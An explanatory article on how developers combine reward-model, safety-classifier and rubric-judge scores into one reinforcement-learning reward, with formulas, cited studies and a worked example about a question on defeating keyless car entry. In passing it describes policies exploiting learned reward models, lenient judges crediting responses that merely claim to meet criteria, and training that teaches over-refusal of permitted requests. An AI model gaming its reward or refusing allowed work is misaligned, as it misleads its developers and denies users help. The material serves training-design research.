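# Combining reward models, safety classifiers and rubric judges into one training signal

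## What the three kinds of scorer measure and why their scores are combined

Developers train large language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text, and then learns to imitate good answers that people have written. In a further stage, the model writes responses to prompts, automatic graders score them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often use several graders together. One predicts which response people would prefer, another estimates whether a text breaks a content policy, and another checks the text against a written list of requirements. The algorithm needs a single number or label, so the developer has to combine the scores. The method of combining them affects how the finished model behaves, especially when the most useful answer to a question is also dangerous.

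Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. A *scorer* is anything that automatically scores a response, and the *combined reward* is the single number that the training algorithm uses.

### The training loop

People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities such as tone or harmlessness rarely have one correct answer to imitate. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give these as reasons for training on scores at all. They write the goal of that training in roughly this form:

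$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward. The second term is the *KL penalty*. The KL divergence is zero when the policy's response distribution matches that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the model before this training stage, and it grows as the two distributions become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

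The penalty is there because scorers make mistakes, and without it the policy may learn to write responses that score well but read badly. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on a family of openly released models, reports that the penalty made training more stable and reduced cases where the reward model's scores were high but human ratings were low. However, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations of the algorithm described next remove the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero.

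That algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For each prompt it works as follows:

1. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses.
2. The scorers produce one combined reward $r_i$ for each response.
3. The algorithm converts each reward into an *advantage*, which measures how much better the response did than the rest of its group:

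$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

4. The algorithm makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and it clips the update so that no single step goes too far.

The older standard, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO instead uses the average reward of a group of responses to the same question. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a reasoning model on 16 responses to each of 32 questions per training step, for a total of 512 scored responses.

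Only differences between rewards within a group affect training, so adding ten points to every reward changes nothing. As *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes about reward design, if all the responses to a prompt receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if all the responses were bad.

Combined scores can be used outside reinforcement learning. The Llama 2 team also sampled several responses to each prompt, kept the one with the highest score and fine-tuned the model on it. Other developers use scores to label a *preference pair*, which is two responses to one prompt, with the better one marked. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on such pairs without first fitting a separate reward model. *RUBAS* (2026), a study of safety in AI agents, included a DPO comparison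 run that used the study's combined reward to score 12 sampled responses for each training example.

GRPO depends on the size of the gaps between rewards, while picking the best sample depends only on which response scored highest, and a preference label depends only on which of two responses scored higher. A combining rule that widens some gaps without changing the order of the responses will therefore change GRPO training but not the choice of best sample or the preference labels.

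### Reward models

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number for a prompt and response instead of a prediction of the next word. Its training data are comparisons. For each prompt, a person or another AI system has marked one response as better, $y_w$, and one as worse, $y_l$. Developers then assume the *Bradley–Terry model*, in which the score difference determines the probability of the preference:

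$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The training loss for a pair is $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$. It is close to zero when the better response scores far above the worse one, and large when the worse one scores higher.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so comparisons can never fix the absolute level of the scores, as Liu and colleagues point out. A reward model's output has no upper or lower limit and no meaningful zero, so a score of −1 does not by itself mean that a response is bad. Training choices also affect how spread out the scores are, so a one-point difference may not mean the same thing in two reward models. For example, *Llama 2* describes an extra margin in the loss that pushed scores further apart for pairs that annotators had called clearly different.

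Reward models are least reliable on close calls. Meta's safety reward model picked the right response in 94.3% of the safety test pairs that annotators had marked "significantly better", but in only 55.3% of those they had marked "negligibly better" or unsure, where guessing would get 50%. The model is also less accurate on responses unlike those it was trained on. Each round of training changes the policy's responses, which can make the reward model's accuracy fall quickly, so Meta's developers collected fresh comparisons from the latest version before each new round.

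Reward models can also learn preferences that nobody intended. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) includes a case study of a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. DeepSeek's developers tried to prevent a similar problem with length by keeping the better and worse responses in their 66,000 helpfulness pairs about equally long overall. Some errors start with the human labellers. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) describe annotators at OpenAI who, when ranking answers about self-harm, favoured those with a US suicide hotline number, which doesn't help people elsewhere.

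### Safety classifiers

A safety classifier learns from texts labelled individually, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". DeepSeek trained its safety model this way on responses to 106,000 prompts. The classifier outputs a probability between 0 and 1 which, unlike a Bradley–Terry score, is meant to be interpretable without comparison to another score. Developers often set a threshold above which a text counts as unsafe.

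Many current safety classifiers, also called guard models, are language models that write their verdict as text. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that such models do not output class probabilities directly. Developers usually have to derive a probability from the likelihood the model assigns to each verdict word, and that probability may be a poor guide to how often the verdict is right.

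The best-known error of safety classifiers is flagging harmless prompts because of sensitive wording. The standard example is a question about how to "kill" a computer process. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guard models on harmless prompts that contained words typical of attacks on AI systems. The guard model Granite wrongly flagged 1.77% of prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. Qwen3Guard's error rate rose from zero to 3.54%, and its average confidence in those wrong verdicts was about 78%. In training, such false alarms can teach a model *over-refusal*, the habit of declining requests that the rules allow.

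The problem looks much worse on some tests than on others. ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on those prompts, but in *TRACE* (2026), a comparison of 18 guard models, the ShieldGemma series had a much higher rate of false alarms than of misses. Labeling may explain part of the disagreement. In its error analysis, *GLiGuard* (2026) found that a notable portion of its model's apparent false alarms were on texts whose "safe" label was debatable.

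A classifier in a training loop has to judge responses, and classifiers make a different error on that task. In *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages and cultures, guard models were more likely to flag a response if the prompt was harmful, whatever the response contained. The reverse also happened, with Llama Guard 3 (8B) misclassifying over 99% of harmful responses to harmless prompts. The first error is a problem for GRPO. If the classifier flags both a polite refusal and a set of dangerous instructions because they answer the same harmful prompt, it can't help the algorithm tell them apart.

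### Rubric judges and programmatic checks

A rubric judge is a language model that scores a response against written criteria, such as "the refusal is not judgmental". It may be a general-purpose model with a suitable prompt or a smaller model trained for grading. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) write the usual rubric reward as a weighted sum of criterion scores. Rubrics can also list faults to avoid. The formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds credit for each fault a response avoids, then divides by the total absolute weight so the score lies between 0 and 1. For example, if two desired qualities have weights 5 and 3 and one fault has weight −2, a response with only the first quality and no fault scores (5 + 0 + 2)/10 = 0.7.

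*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to get a criterion score from a judge: a written verdict, the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no", and a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The probe agreed best with the reference judgments. When used as the reward for GRPO, a probe on a 1.7-billion-parameter model raised a policy's score on a science rubric from 0.232 to 0.643. An 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote its verdicts raised it to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

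Judges vary widely in accuracy. When Mu and colleagues broke a safety policy down into yes-or-no statements, their smallest grader was right 43.78% of the time and their largest 93.63%. But a strong judge doesn't make up for a vague criterion. "Helpful" depends on what the user wanted, and for such broad qualities Shan and Shao cite rank correlations with human consensus of only 0.3 to 0.4 (1 would mean identical rankings). A lenient judge may also accept a response that merely claims to meet the criterion.

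The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) started with the grades "fully", "partially" and "not satisfied", found the middle one noisy, and converted everything to yes or no. It also reports that the quality of the rubric often mattered more than the strength of the judge. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that equal weights do not give even clear criteria equal influence, because judges score some more decisively than others.

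A programmatic check is ordinary code that makes few mistakes within a narrow range. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses such checks for length, keywords, formatting and counting, but acknowledges that they cannot verify whether a text is true or well reasoned. When a problem has a definite answer, code can also check correctness. DeepSeek's developers scored mathematics by checking final answers and scored programs by running tests. They did not use learned reward models for these tasks because the policy tended to exploit them.

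### Three responses to one prompt

Each scorer misses things that another one catches. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two qualities sometimes conflict. On helpfulness test pairs, the helpfulness model was right 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On safety pairs, the safety model was right 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, so the case for specialised scorers was stronger for helpfulness than for safety. Scorers may also score different parts of a response. DeepSeek's helpfulness model scored only the final summary, while its safety model scored the reasoning as well.

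A hypothetical example shows the effect of simply adding the scores. A prompt asks how car thieves defeat keyless entry systems. Response A gives working steps, Response B refuses outright, and Response C explains the weakness in general terms and advises owners on how to protect their cars. The rubric mostly rewards complete and clear answers, so B earns only a few points, for avoiding faults.

| Response | Helpfulness reward model | Probability of being safe | Rubric score (out of 10) | Raw sum |
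|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: working steps | 4.0 | 0.10 | 7 | 11.1 |
| B: flat refusal | −1.0 | 0.99 | 3 | 2.99 |
| C: overview with protective advice | 2.5 | 0.90 | 6 | 9.4 |

The unsafe response, A, scores highest. If these three responses form a GRPO group, their advantages are about +0.94 for A, −1.39 for B and +0.45 for C, so the update pushes the policy towards A's working steps about twice as strongly as towards C's protective overview.

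None of the scores is obviously wrong. The classifier gives A a 90% probability of being unsafe. The helpfulness model puts A 1.5 points above C, which under the Bradley–Terry model means that about 82% of comparisons on helpfulness alone would favour A. That is plausible if the person comparing them wants the question answered in full. The problem comes from adding the scores. A leads C by 1.5 points on helpfulness and 1 point on the rubric, and its poor safety score reduces that lead by only 0.8.

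A developer who wants C to win could start by rescaling the scores, since a probability can move the sum by at most one point while the rubric can move it by ten. One comparison run in *RUBAS* coded a guard model's verdict as +1 or −1, which makes the gap between safe and unsafe twice as wide as scoring it 1 or 0 would. The developer could also replace the plain sum, in which enough helpfulness can always offset a lack of safety. Multiplying the scores or setting a minimum for one of them can prevent that. Perhaps the helpfulness model should not count for a question about theft, or the classifier for a question about baking. If the scores go into a weighted sum, someone has to choose the weights, either by hand or by fitting them to human rankings of sample responses.

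## Putting scores on a common scale

In the keyless-entry example, the response with working steps ranked first because the sum combined scores measured in different units. Rescaling the scores before adding them can correct this, but some rescaling methods still put the dangerous response first.

### What the raw numbers mean

A reward model learns only score differences, usually between responses to the same prompt. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that its scores therefore contain an unknown constant, which can differ between prompts. If the scores are simply added under GRPO, the constant has no effect because subtracting the group average removes it. It matters once a developer sets a fixed threshold or applies a nonlinear function. For example, if all the helpfulness model's scores for the car prompt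 were 10 points lower, its predicted preferences would be the same, but a sigmoid would turn A's score into 0.002 instead of 0.98.

Comparing answers to different prompts would fix each prompt's constant relative to the others. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason to restrict comparisons to a single prompt and argues that mixing prompts can improve label quality.

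A classifier's probability scale compresses differences near 0 and 1. Raising the predicted probability that a response is safe from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the estimated risk from 10% to 1%, while raising it from 0.50 to 0.59 only cuts the risk from 50% to 41%. Yet both changes add 0.09 to the combined score.

How widely rubric scores spread depends on the judge. In *MAGIC* (2025), a study of essay grading, model graders scored near the middle of the scale, while human graders used all of it. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of 15 Thai bar-exam answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Another judge in the study gave scores from 4 to 10.

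Changing the endpoints of the scale also changes the grades. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same answers on thirteen scales and converted the results to 0–100. On average over the other twelve scales, 14.2% of the scores differed by more than 10 points from those on the 0–5 scale. The rate was 19.9% for tasks that call for judgment, such as writing, and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers. It was highest for scales with awkward endpoints, at 16.0% for a scale from 6 to 7 and 81.5% for one from 6.2 to 7.2. Dividing by the width of the scale afterwards can't undo this, because the judge has already given different grades.

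### Influence is weight times spread

The effect of spread on training follows from the GRPO formula. Let the combined reward of response $i$ be $R_i=\sum_k w_k s_{ik}$, where $s_{ik}$ is its score from scorer $k$ and $w_k$ is that scorer's weight. Within the group, scorer $k$ has mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the *z-score* $z_{ik}=(s_{ik}-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$ gives the distance of a score from the mean in standard deviations. Subtracting the mean of $R$ and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma_R$ gives the advantage:

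$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R)}{\sigma_R}=\sum_k \frac{w_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_R}\,z_{ik}$$

The update multiplies each scorer's z-score by that scorer's weight and standard deviation. In the running example, the standard deviations are 2.09 for helpfulness, 0.40 for safety and 1.70 for the rubric, so with equal weights the three multipliers are 0.60, 0.11 and 0.49. The safety classifier would need about 5.2 times the helpfulness model's weight to have the same multiplier.

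People who build league tables and development indices have the same problem. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) imagine a dean who averages scores for publications, teaching and administration, intending them to count equally. If the three scores are uncorrelated and have variances of 7, 1 and 1 respectively, publications account for 78% of the variance in the average.

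In two training experiments, one reward had more influence than the other. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026) trained a text-to-speech model on a sound-quality score and a speaker-similarity score. Without division by the standard deviation, sound quality improved faster and similarity more slowly, which fits the similarity score's smaller spread. *Two is better than one* (2026) added a reward based on a language model's certainty to one based on voting among its answers. The certainty reward contributed roughly ten times as much to the gradient, and accuracy fell.

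### Z-scores

The simplest remedy is to add the z-scores instead of the raw scores, which makes every spread equal to 1. Over the three responses this gives:

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Rubric | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: working steps | 1.03 | −1.41 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| B: flat refusal | −1.35 | 0.82 | −1.37 | −1.91 |
| C: overview with protective advice | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 1.30 |

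C now has the highest score, but the GRPO advantages are +0.94 for C, +0.44 for A and −1.38 for B, so training still makes the working steps more likely. This happens because the helpfulness and rubric scores are correlated. They rank the responses in the same order, with almost the same relative gaps, and together they outweigh the classifier.

When scores overlap like this, giving them equal spreads doesn't give them equal influence. The dean in Paruolo's example still has this problem after standardizing the scores. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7 and neither is correlated with publications, the average's squared correlation with teaching is about three times its squared correlation with publications.

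Paruolo and colleagues also discuss an older measure that accounts for correlation, the *effective weight*, which is the covariance between a weighted score and the total, divided by the variance of the total. Effective weights add up to 1, but they can be negative, which makes them hard to interpret as shares. In the raw sum of the running example, safety has an effective weight of −8%, which means that higher totals went with lower safety. After standardizing, it is −29% even though a safe response now wins, so a developer who relied on this number alone would think that rescaling had made things worse.

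Z-scores also depend on which responses go into the mean and standard deviation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) computes them over a training batch:

$$\hat r(y_i)=\frac{r(y_i)-\mu}{\sigma+\epsilon},\qquad \epsilon=10^{-6}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero when all the scores are equal. The method then multiplies two standardized bonus rewards by 0.1 so they stay small relative to the main quality reward. *ReCal* (2026) standardizes advantages separately for each dataset so that datasets with large rewards don't dominate. Other developers standardize each reward within the group of responses to one prompt.

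A batch contains many prompts, so the unknown constant matters again. If helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1 among responses to the same prompt, and the prompt averages have a standard deviation of 3, the standard deviation over the batch is about 3.2. Dividing by it shrinks the differences between responses to less than a third of their original size. The scorer loses influence because of variation between prompts, which has nothing to do with which response is better.

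Standardizing within a group avoids this but can magnify noise. If three harmless replies to a baking question have safety probabilities of 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, their z-scores are −1.22, 0 and +1.22. The differences are now about as large as the one between the working steps and the flat refusal. The constant $\epsilon$ helps only when the spread is close to zero.

With a yes-or-no safety verdict, the penalty also depends on how common violations are. In a batch where 1% of responses are unsafe, the z-scores of a safe and an unsafe response are about 10 apart. When half the responses are unsafe, they are only 2 apart, so the penalty for each violation weakens as violations rise from 1% to half of the batch. Paruolo and colleagues describe the more general problem that standardization suits skewed scores poorly and makes results from different periods hard to compare.

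Fixed statistics avoid the drift. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) measured each reward's standard deviation once, on about 5% of the training set, and set the initial weight to $1/\sigma$. It then doubled the weight of the topic reward, which the developers considered more important. This separates correcting for units from deciding how much each reward matters, but the fixed values go out of date as the policy changes.

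Sometimes the difference in spread is deliberate, for example when a rubric gives accuracy more points than style. Standardizing each part separately would remove that weighting. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) therefore centres each part and divides them all by the same number, which preserves their relative spreads. This makes sense only if the parts are already in comparable units.

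### Log-odds and reference responses

Another approach converts scores to a unit that has a meaning. The *logit* turns a probability into log-odds, the unit in which Bradley–Terry score differences are already expressed:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, the safety probabilities 0.10, 0.99 and 0.90 become −2.20, 4.60 and 2.20. C's safety lead over A grows from 0.8 to 4.4, which is more than A's combined lead of 2.5 on helpfulness and the rubric, so C wins. The logit spreads out probabilities that are squeezed together near 0 and 1, but it can exaggerate small differences there. Going from 0.999 to 0.9999 adds 2.3 points, although few classifiers can tell such cases apart reliably. Clipping probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99 before the conversion keeps the log-odds within about ±4.6.

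The sigmoid goes the other way and turns a reward model's score into a number between 0 and 1. Because of the unknown constant, this number means nothing until the developer subtracts the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})\big)$$

The constant cancels, and the result is the predicted probability that people would prefer the response to the reference. With C as the reference, the helpfulness scores become 0.82 for A, 0.03 for B and 0.50 for C. With B as the reference, they become 0.99, 0.50 and 0.97. Most of the difference between A and C disappears because every decent answer scores close to 1 against a weak reference.

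Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference for harmlessness. A refusal is a poor standard for helpfulness, so for that reference they sampled 64 responses per prompt from the model as it was before reinforcement learning and used the 85th percentile of the reward scores. To avoid sampling for every new prompt, they trained two small models to predict the mean and standard deviation of a prompt's scores, and estimated the percentile by assuming the scores follow a bell curve.

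Their full method also applies a log-sigmoid function, which limits the benefit of raising a score that is already high. In a test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without this function changed nothing, as expected, because the constant cancels out. Applying the function without a reference gave worse results than the raw reward. The experiments used a small version of PaLM 2, now an old model, but the argument about the constant is mathematical and applies to any Bradley–Terry reward.

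### Recalibrating a classifier

Log-odds are only as good as the probability behind them. *Temperature scaling* corrects overconfidence by dividing the log-odds by a number $T$, which the developer fits to labelled examples kept out of training:

$$p'=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{logit}(p)}{T}\right)$$

A $T$ above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested this on six general-purpose language models that had to flag harmful content from seven benchmarks. All six were overconfident, and the best values of $T$ ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The correction cut calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

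Temperature scaling never changes which of two texts the classifier scores as safer, but it can change the winner once other scores are added. With $T=3$, the safety log-odds in the running example shrink to −0.73, 1.53 and 0.73. C's safety lead over A falls from 4.4 to 1.5, and A wins again. If the classifier was that overconfident, C's original lead was too large. A developer who still wants C to win should explicitly give safety a larger weight rather than rely on poor calibration. If the developer converts the log-odds to z-scores, temperature scaling has no effect, because $T$ cancels out.

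A single temperature does not correct a classifier that is biased toward one label. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items in Hu's test, and it flags just as many after scaling. Its calibration error was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on harmless ones. The labelled examples used for calibration also have to resemble the training responses. About half of Hu's items were harmful, and a classifier calibrated on that mix will overestimate the risk in a batch where one response in fifty is unsafe.

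Dedicated guard models were better calibrated on average than the general-purpose models in Hu's comparison. But in *Safety Reconstructed*, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard had less reliable confidence estimates despite being among the strongest classifiers. The best correction may depend on the task. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* found in 2024 that temperature scaling helped more with judging responses, which is what a training loop needs to do, than with judging prompts.

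### Ranks and quantiles

A developer who doesn't trust the sizes of the scores can use only their order. If the best response on each scorer gets 3 points, the middle one 2 and the worst 1, adding a constant to a scorer's outputs or changing their unit doesn't affect the result. In the running example, A gets 7 points, C gets 6 and B gets 5. Ranking treats the safety gap between 0.10 and 0.90 as equal to the gap between 0.90 and 0.99. A therefore loses only one point to C for a much lower safety score, the same as C loses to B for a slightly lower one.

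A quantile keeps more information because it gives the share of a larger reference sample that scored lower. If nearly all earlier responses to similar prompts had a safety probability above 0.85, A would fall at the bottom, with B and C far above it. The result depends on the choice of sample, as a z-score does.

The next table gives the sums under each method, with equal weights. "Min–max" subtracts each scorer's lowest score and divides by that scorer's range, so its scores run from 0 to 1.

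| Scaling | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 11.10 | 2.99 | 9.40 | A |
| Z-scores | 0.61 | −1.91 | 1.30 | C |
| Min–max | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2.35 | C |
| Safety as log-odds | 8.80 | 6.60 | 10.70 | C |
| Safety as log-odds, $T=3$ | 10.27 | 3.53 | 9.23 | A |
| Helpfulness as probability of beating C, rubric divided by 10 | 1.62 | 1.32 | 2.00 | C |
| Ranks | 7 | 5 | 6 | A |

### Criteria from the same judge

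Scores on different rubric criteria seem to need no rescaling, because one judge gives them all in the same unit. Fan and colleagues measured how far the criteria still differ in influence. Their score $D_{ik}$ is the log-probability that the judge answers "yes" when asked if response $i$ meets criterion $k$, minus the log-probability of "no". They define the *reward gain* $\Delta_k$ of a criterion as the average score of responses that truly meet it minus the average score of those that don't. Each score then splits into three parts:

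$$D_{ik}=a_k+\Delta_k Y_{ik}+\varepsilon_{ik}$$

Here $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if the response truly meets the criterion and 0 otherwise, $a_k$ is the average score of responses that fail it, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is the rest of the score. When the developer averages $K$ criteria with equal weights, meeting criterion $k$ adds $\Delta_k/K$ to the reward on average, so criteria that the judge scores more decisively count for more. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged about 22 and had a standard deviation of about 9.

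The reward difference between two responses splits in the same way. If $S_i$ is the number of criteria that response $i$ meets and $\bar\Delta$ is the average gain, then

$$R_i-R_j=\underbrace{\frac{\bar\Delta\,(S_i-S_j)}{K}}_{\text{base signal}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\Delta_k-\bar\Delta)(Y_{ik}-Y_{jk})}_{\text{gain imbalance}}+\underbrace{\frac1K\sum_k(\varepsilon_{ik}-\varepsilon_{jk})}_{\text{residual}}$$

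Suppose three criteria have gains of 20, 6 and 4. Response A meets the last two, and response B meets only the first. The base signal favours A by 3.3 points because A meets one more criterion, but the gain imbalance favours B by 6.7. Without residuals, B therefore wins by 3.3 despite being the worse response. Imbalance can also help when the better response meets the high-gain criteria. On PointRubric, a dataset with a true label for every criterion, Mistral-7B's scores ranked 99.00% of pairs correctly when the imbalance favoured the better response and 86.44% when it favoured the worse one.

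Replacing each score with $(D_{ik}-a_k)/\Delta_k$ makes every gain equal to 1, but it made the ranking worse when Fan and colleagues tried it using the true labels. The share of response groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.30% to 70.26%, because the division also rescales the residuals. A residual of 3 points becomes 0.15 on a criterion with a gain of 20, but 0.75 on a criterion with a gain of 4. The criteria that the judge separates least clearly therefore contribute the most noise. Estimation error may also explain part of the drop, since the researchers estimated each gain from the few responses in a single group.

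Their alternative, Dual-Center Clipping, needs no labels. For each prompt it pools the judge's scores on all responses and criteria and sorts them. It then splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimizes the total distance of the scores from their cluster's median. The two medians, $c_-$ and $c_+$, become limits for every score:

$$h_{ik}=\min\{c_+,\max\{c_-,D_{ik}\}\}$$

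The reward is the average of the clipped scores, so no single criterion can change the difference in reward between two responses by more than $(c_+-c_-)/K$. Scores between the clipping limits are unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of groups in exactly the right order. RubricHub-6 has 16 criteria, six responses per prompt, and labels from a model rather than people.

| Treatment of the judge's scores | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
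|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 75.30 | 14.87 | 84.89 | 36.99 |
| Equalized gains (uses true labels) | 70.26 | 12.39 | 79.14 | 21.95 |
| Sigmoid | 74.58 | 13.45 | 85.13 | 36.11 |
| Yes or no | 31.41 | 2.30 | 62.83 | 17.17 |
| Rank-based | 65.95 | 13.81 | 84.65 | 38.76 |
| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.22 | 16.11 | 85.37 | 42.12 |

Clipping came first in all four columns, but using a better judge helped far more than improving how the scores were treated. On PointRubric's separate test set, where the reference order came from the benchmark's weighted total, Qwen's raw scores did slightly better than its clipped scores (81.57% against 81.00%). The lower limit adds little, since clipping only from above put 1,004 of 1,964 groups in the right order, compared with 1,007 for the full method.

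The gain in training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing tasks with 31 or 32 criteria each, using Qwen3.6-27B as the judge. On WritingBench, where a separate model grades the writing, the untrained policy scored 43.32. Training raised this to 45.83 with raw scores, 48.53 with sigmoid scores and 52.24 with clipped scores, averaged over three runs. Clipping may help GRPO by stopping one extreme score from dominating the advantage, even where the ranking was already right.

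The method applies the same two limits to every score, which assumes that all the scores are log-odds from one judge. To add a reward model and a safety classifier, a developer would first have to convert their scores to a comparable unit.

### What yes-or-no scores lose

Binary scores are the most drastic way to equalize spread within a rubric. The *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* describes a switch to binary scores in training a model that writes research reports. The middle grade, "partially satisfied", had earned half a point, but it was dropped because strong judge models agreed less on it, both with each other and with human experts. Under the new rule, a partly met requirement earns nothing and a partly present fault counts in full. The rule is meant to keep the policy from collecting credit for half-finished work. The report gives no agreement figures for the three grades.

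The strict rule is a drawback early in training if none of the sampled responses fully meets a hard requirement, because that criterion then scores a good attempt the same as no attempt. Ties also explain the poor yes-or-no results in Fan's table, since the judge finds that many responses meet the same number of criteria. Those figures understate how well binary scores work for training, because exact order counts a tie as an error. In GRPO, a tie only removes the distinction between two responses, which is less harmful than reversing their order and training the policy to favor the worse one.

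Step-DeepResearch removed a middle grade that judges applied inconsistently, whereas Fan's binary version discarded the judge's confidence in its yes-or-no verdict. *JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) found that scores computed from a judge's full distribution over grades usually beat the single grade it would output. A developer can avoid the unreliable middle grade and still keep the confidence by asking a yes-or-no question and using the log-odds of the answer. Converting the log-odds to a probability with a sigmoid may lose much of the benefit, since between 57% and 94% of the sigmoid scores in Fan's tests were above 0.98 or below 0.02.

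A yes-or-no verdict can be an advantage for a safety classifier. With a threshold of 0.5, the flat refusal and the protective overview in the running example both count as safe, so the refusal loses its small lead of 0.09. This widens C's lead over A from 0.69 to 0.82 when the developer adds z-scores. The continuous score would have rewarded the policy for refusing outright even though the overview was acceptable, which can lead to over-refusal. But the threshold has to be well placed, because a response just below it now loses as much as one with working instructions for theft.

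## Adding scores with weights

Once the scores are in comparable units, the most common way to combine them is a weighted sum, $R(x,y)=\sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y)$. The weights determine how much of one score offsets a loss in another. If helpfulness has a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1, a response that gains one point of helpfulness and loses two points of safety keeps the same total. This trade-off is the same for an already dangerous response as for a very safe one, so a high enough score from one scorer can offset any low score from another.

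In the running example, adding the z-scores puts the protective overview, C, ahead of the working steps, A, by 1.30 to 0.61. Doubling the helpfulness weight puts A just ahead, by 1.64 to 1.62. GRPO then gives A an advantage of +0.71 and C an advantage of +0.70, so it makes both more likely by nearly the same amount.

Suppose the developer changes the safety weight instead and leaves the other two at 1. C ranks first for any safety weight from 0.65 to 15.3, and above that the flat refusal, B, ranks first. Training favours C alone in a much narrower range, from 1.43 to 3.34. Below that range A's advantage is positive, and above it B's is. A developer who checked only which response ranked first would miss this. These limits come from one prompt and three responses, so in practice the developer has to tune the weights over many prompts or learn them from human judgments.

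### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can select

We can plot each possible response to a prompt as a dot on a chart, with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis. The *frontier* consists of the dots that no other dot matches or beats on both scores. Responses with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the ratio of the weights sets its slope. Maximizing the sum means sliding that line up and to the right until it reaches the last dot.

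If the frontier is concave, bulging outward like the top right quarter of a circle, every dot on it is the last one the line touches at some slope. If the frontier has a dent, the last dot touched is always outside the dent, so no choice of weights can select a response inside it.

If we leave out the rubric and use only the helpfulness and safety scores from the running example, the straight line between A and B passes through a safety probability of 0.37 at C's helpfulness of 2.5. C's safety probability is 0.90, well above the line, so C has the highest weighted sum for many choices of weights. A clumsier overview that is equally helpful but gives away part of the method might have a safety probability of 0.30, which is below the line. It would be safer than A and more helpful than B, but one of those two would have a higher weighted sum whatever the weights.

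Z-scores can't make any weights select the clumsy overview, because they only shift and stretch the axes, which keeps straight lines straight. A curved transformation such as the logarithm can. If we take the logarithm of the safety probability, the line between A and B corresponds to a probability of 0.20 at the overview's level of helpfulness, so some weights do select the overview. Log-odds move the overview further from being selected, because they raise the required probability to 0.46.

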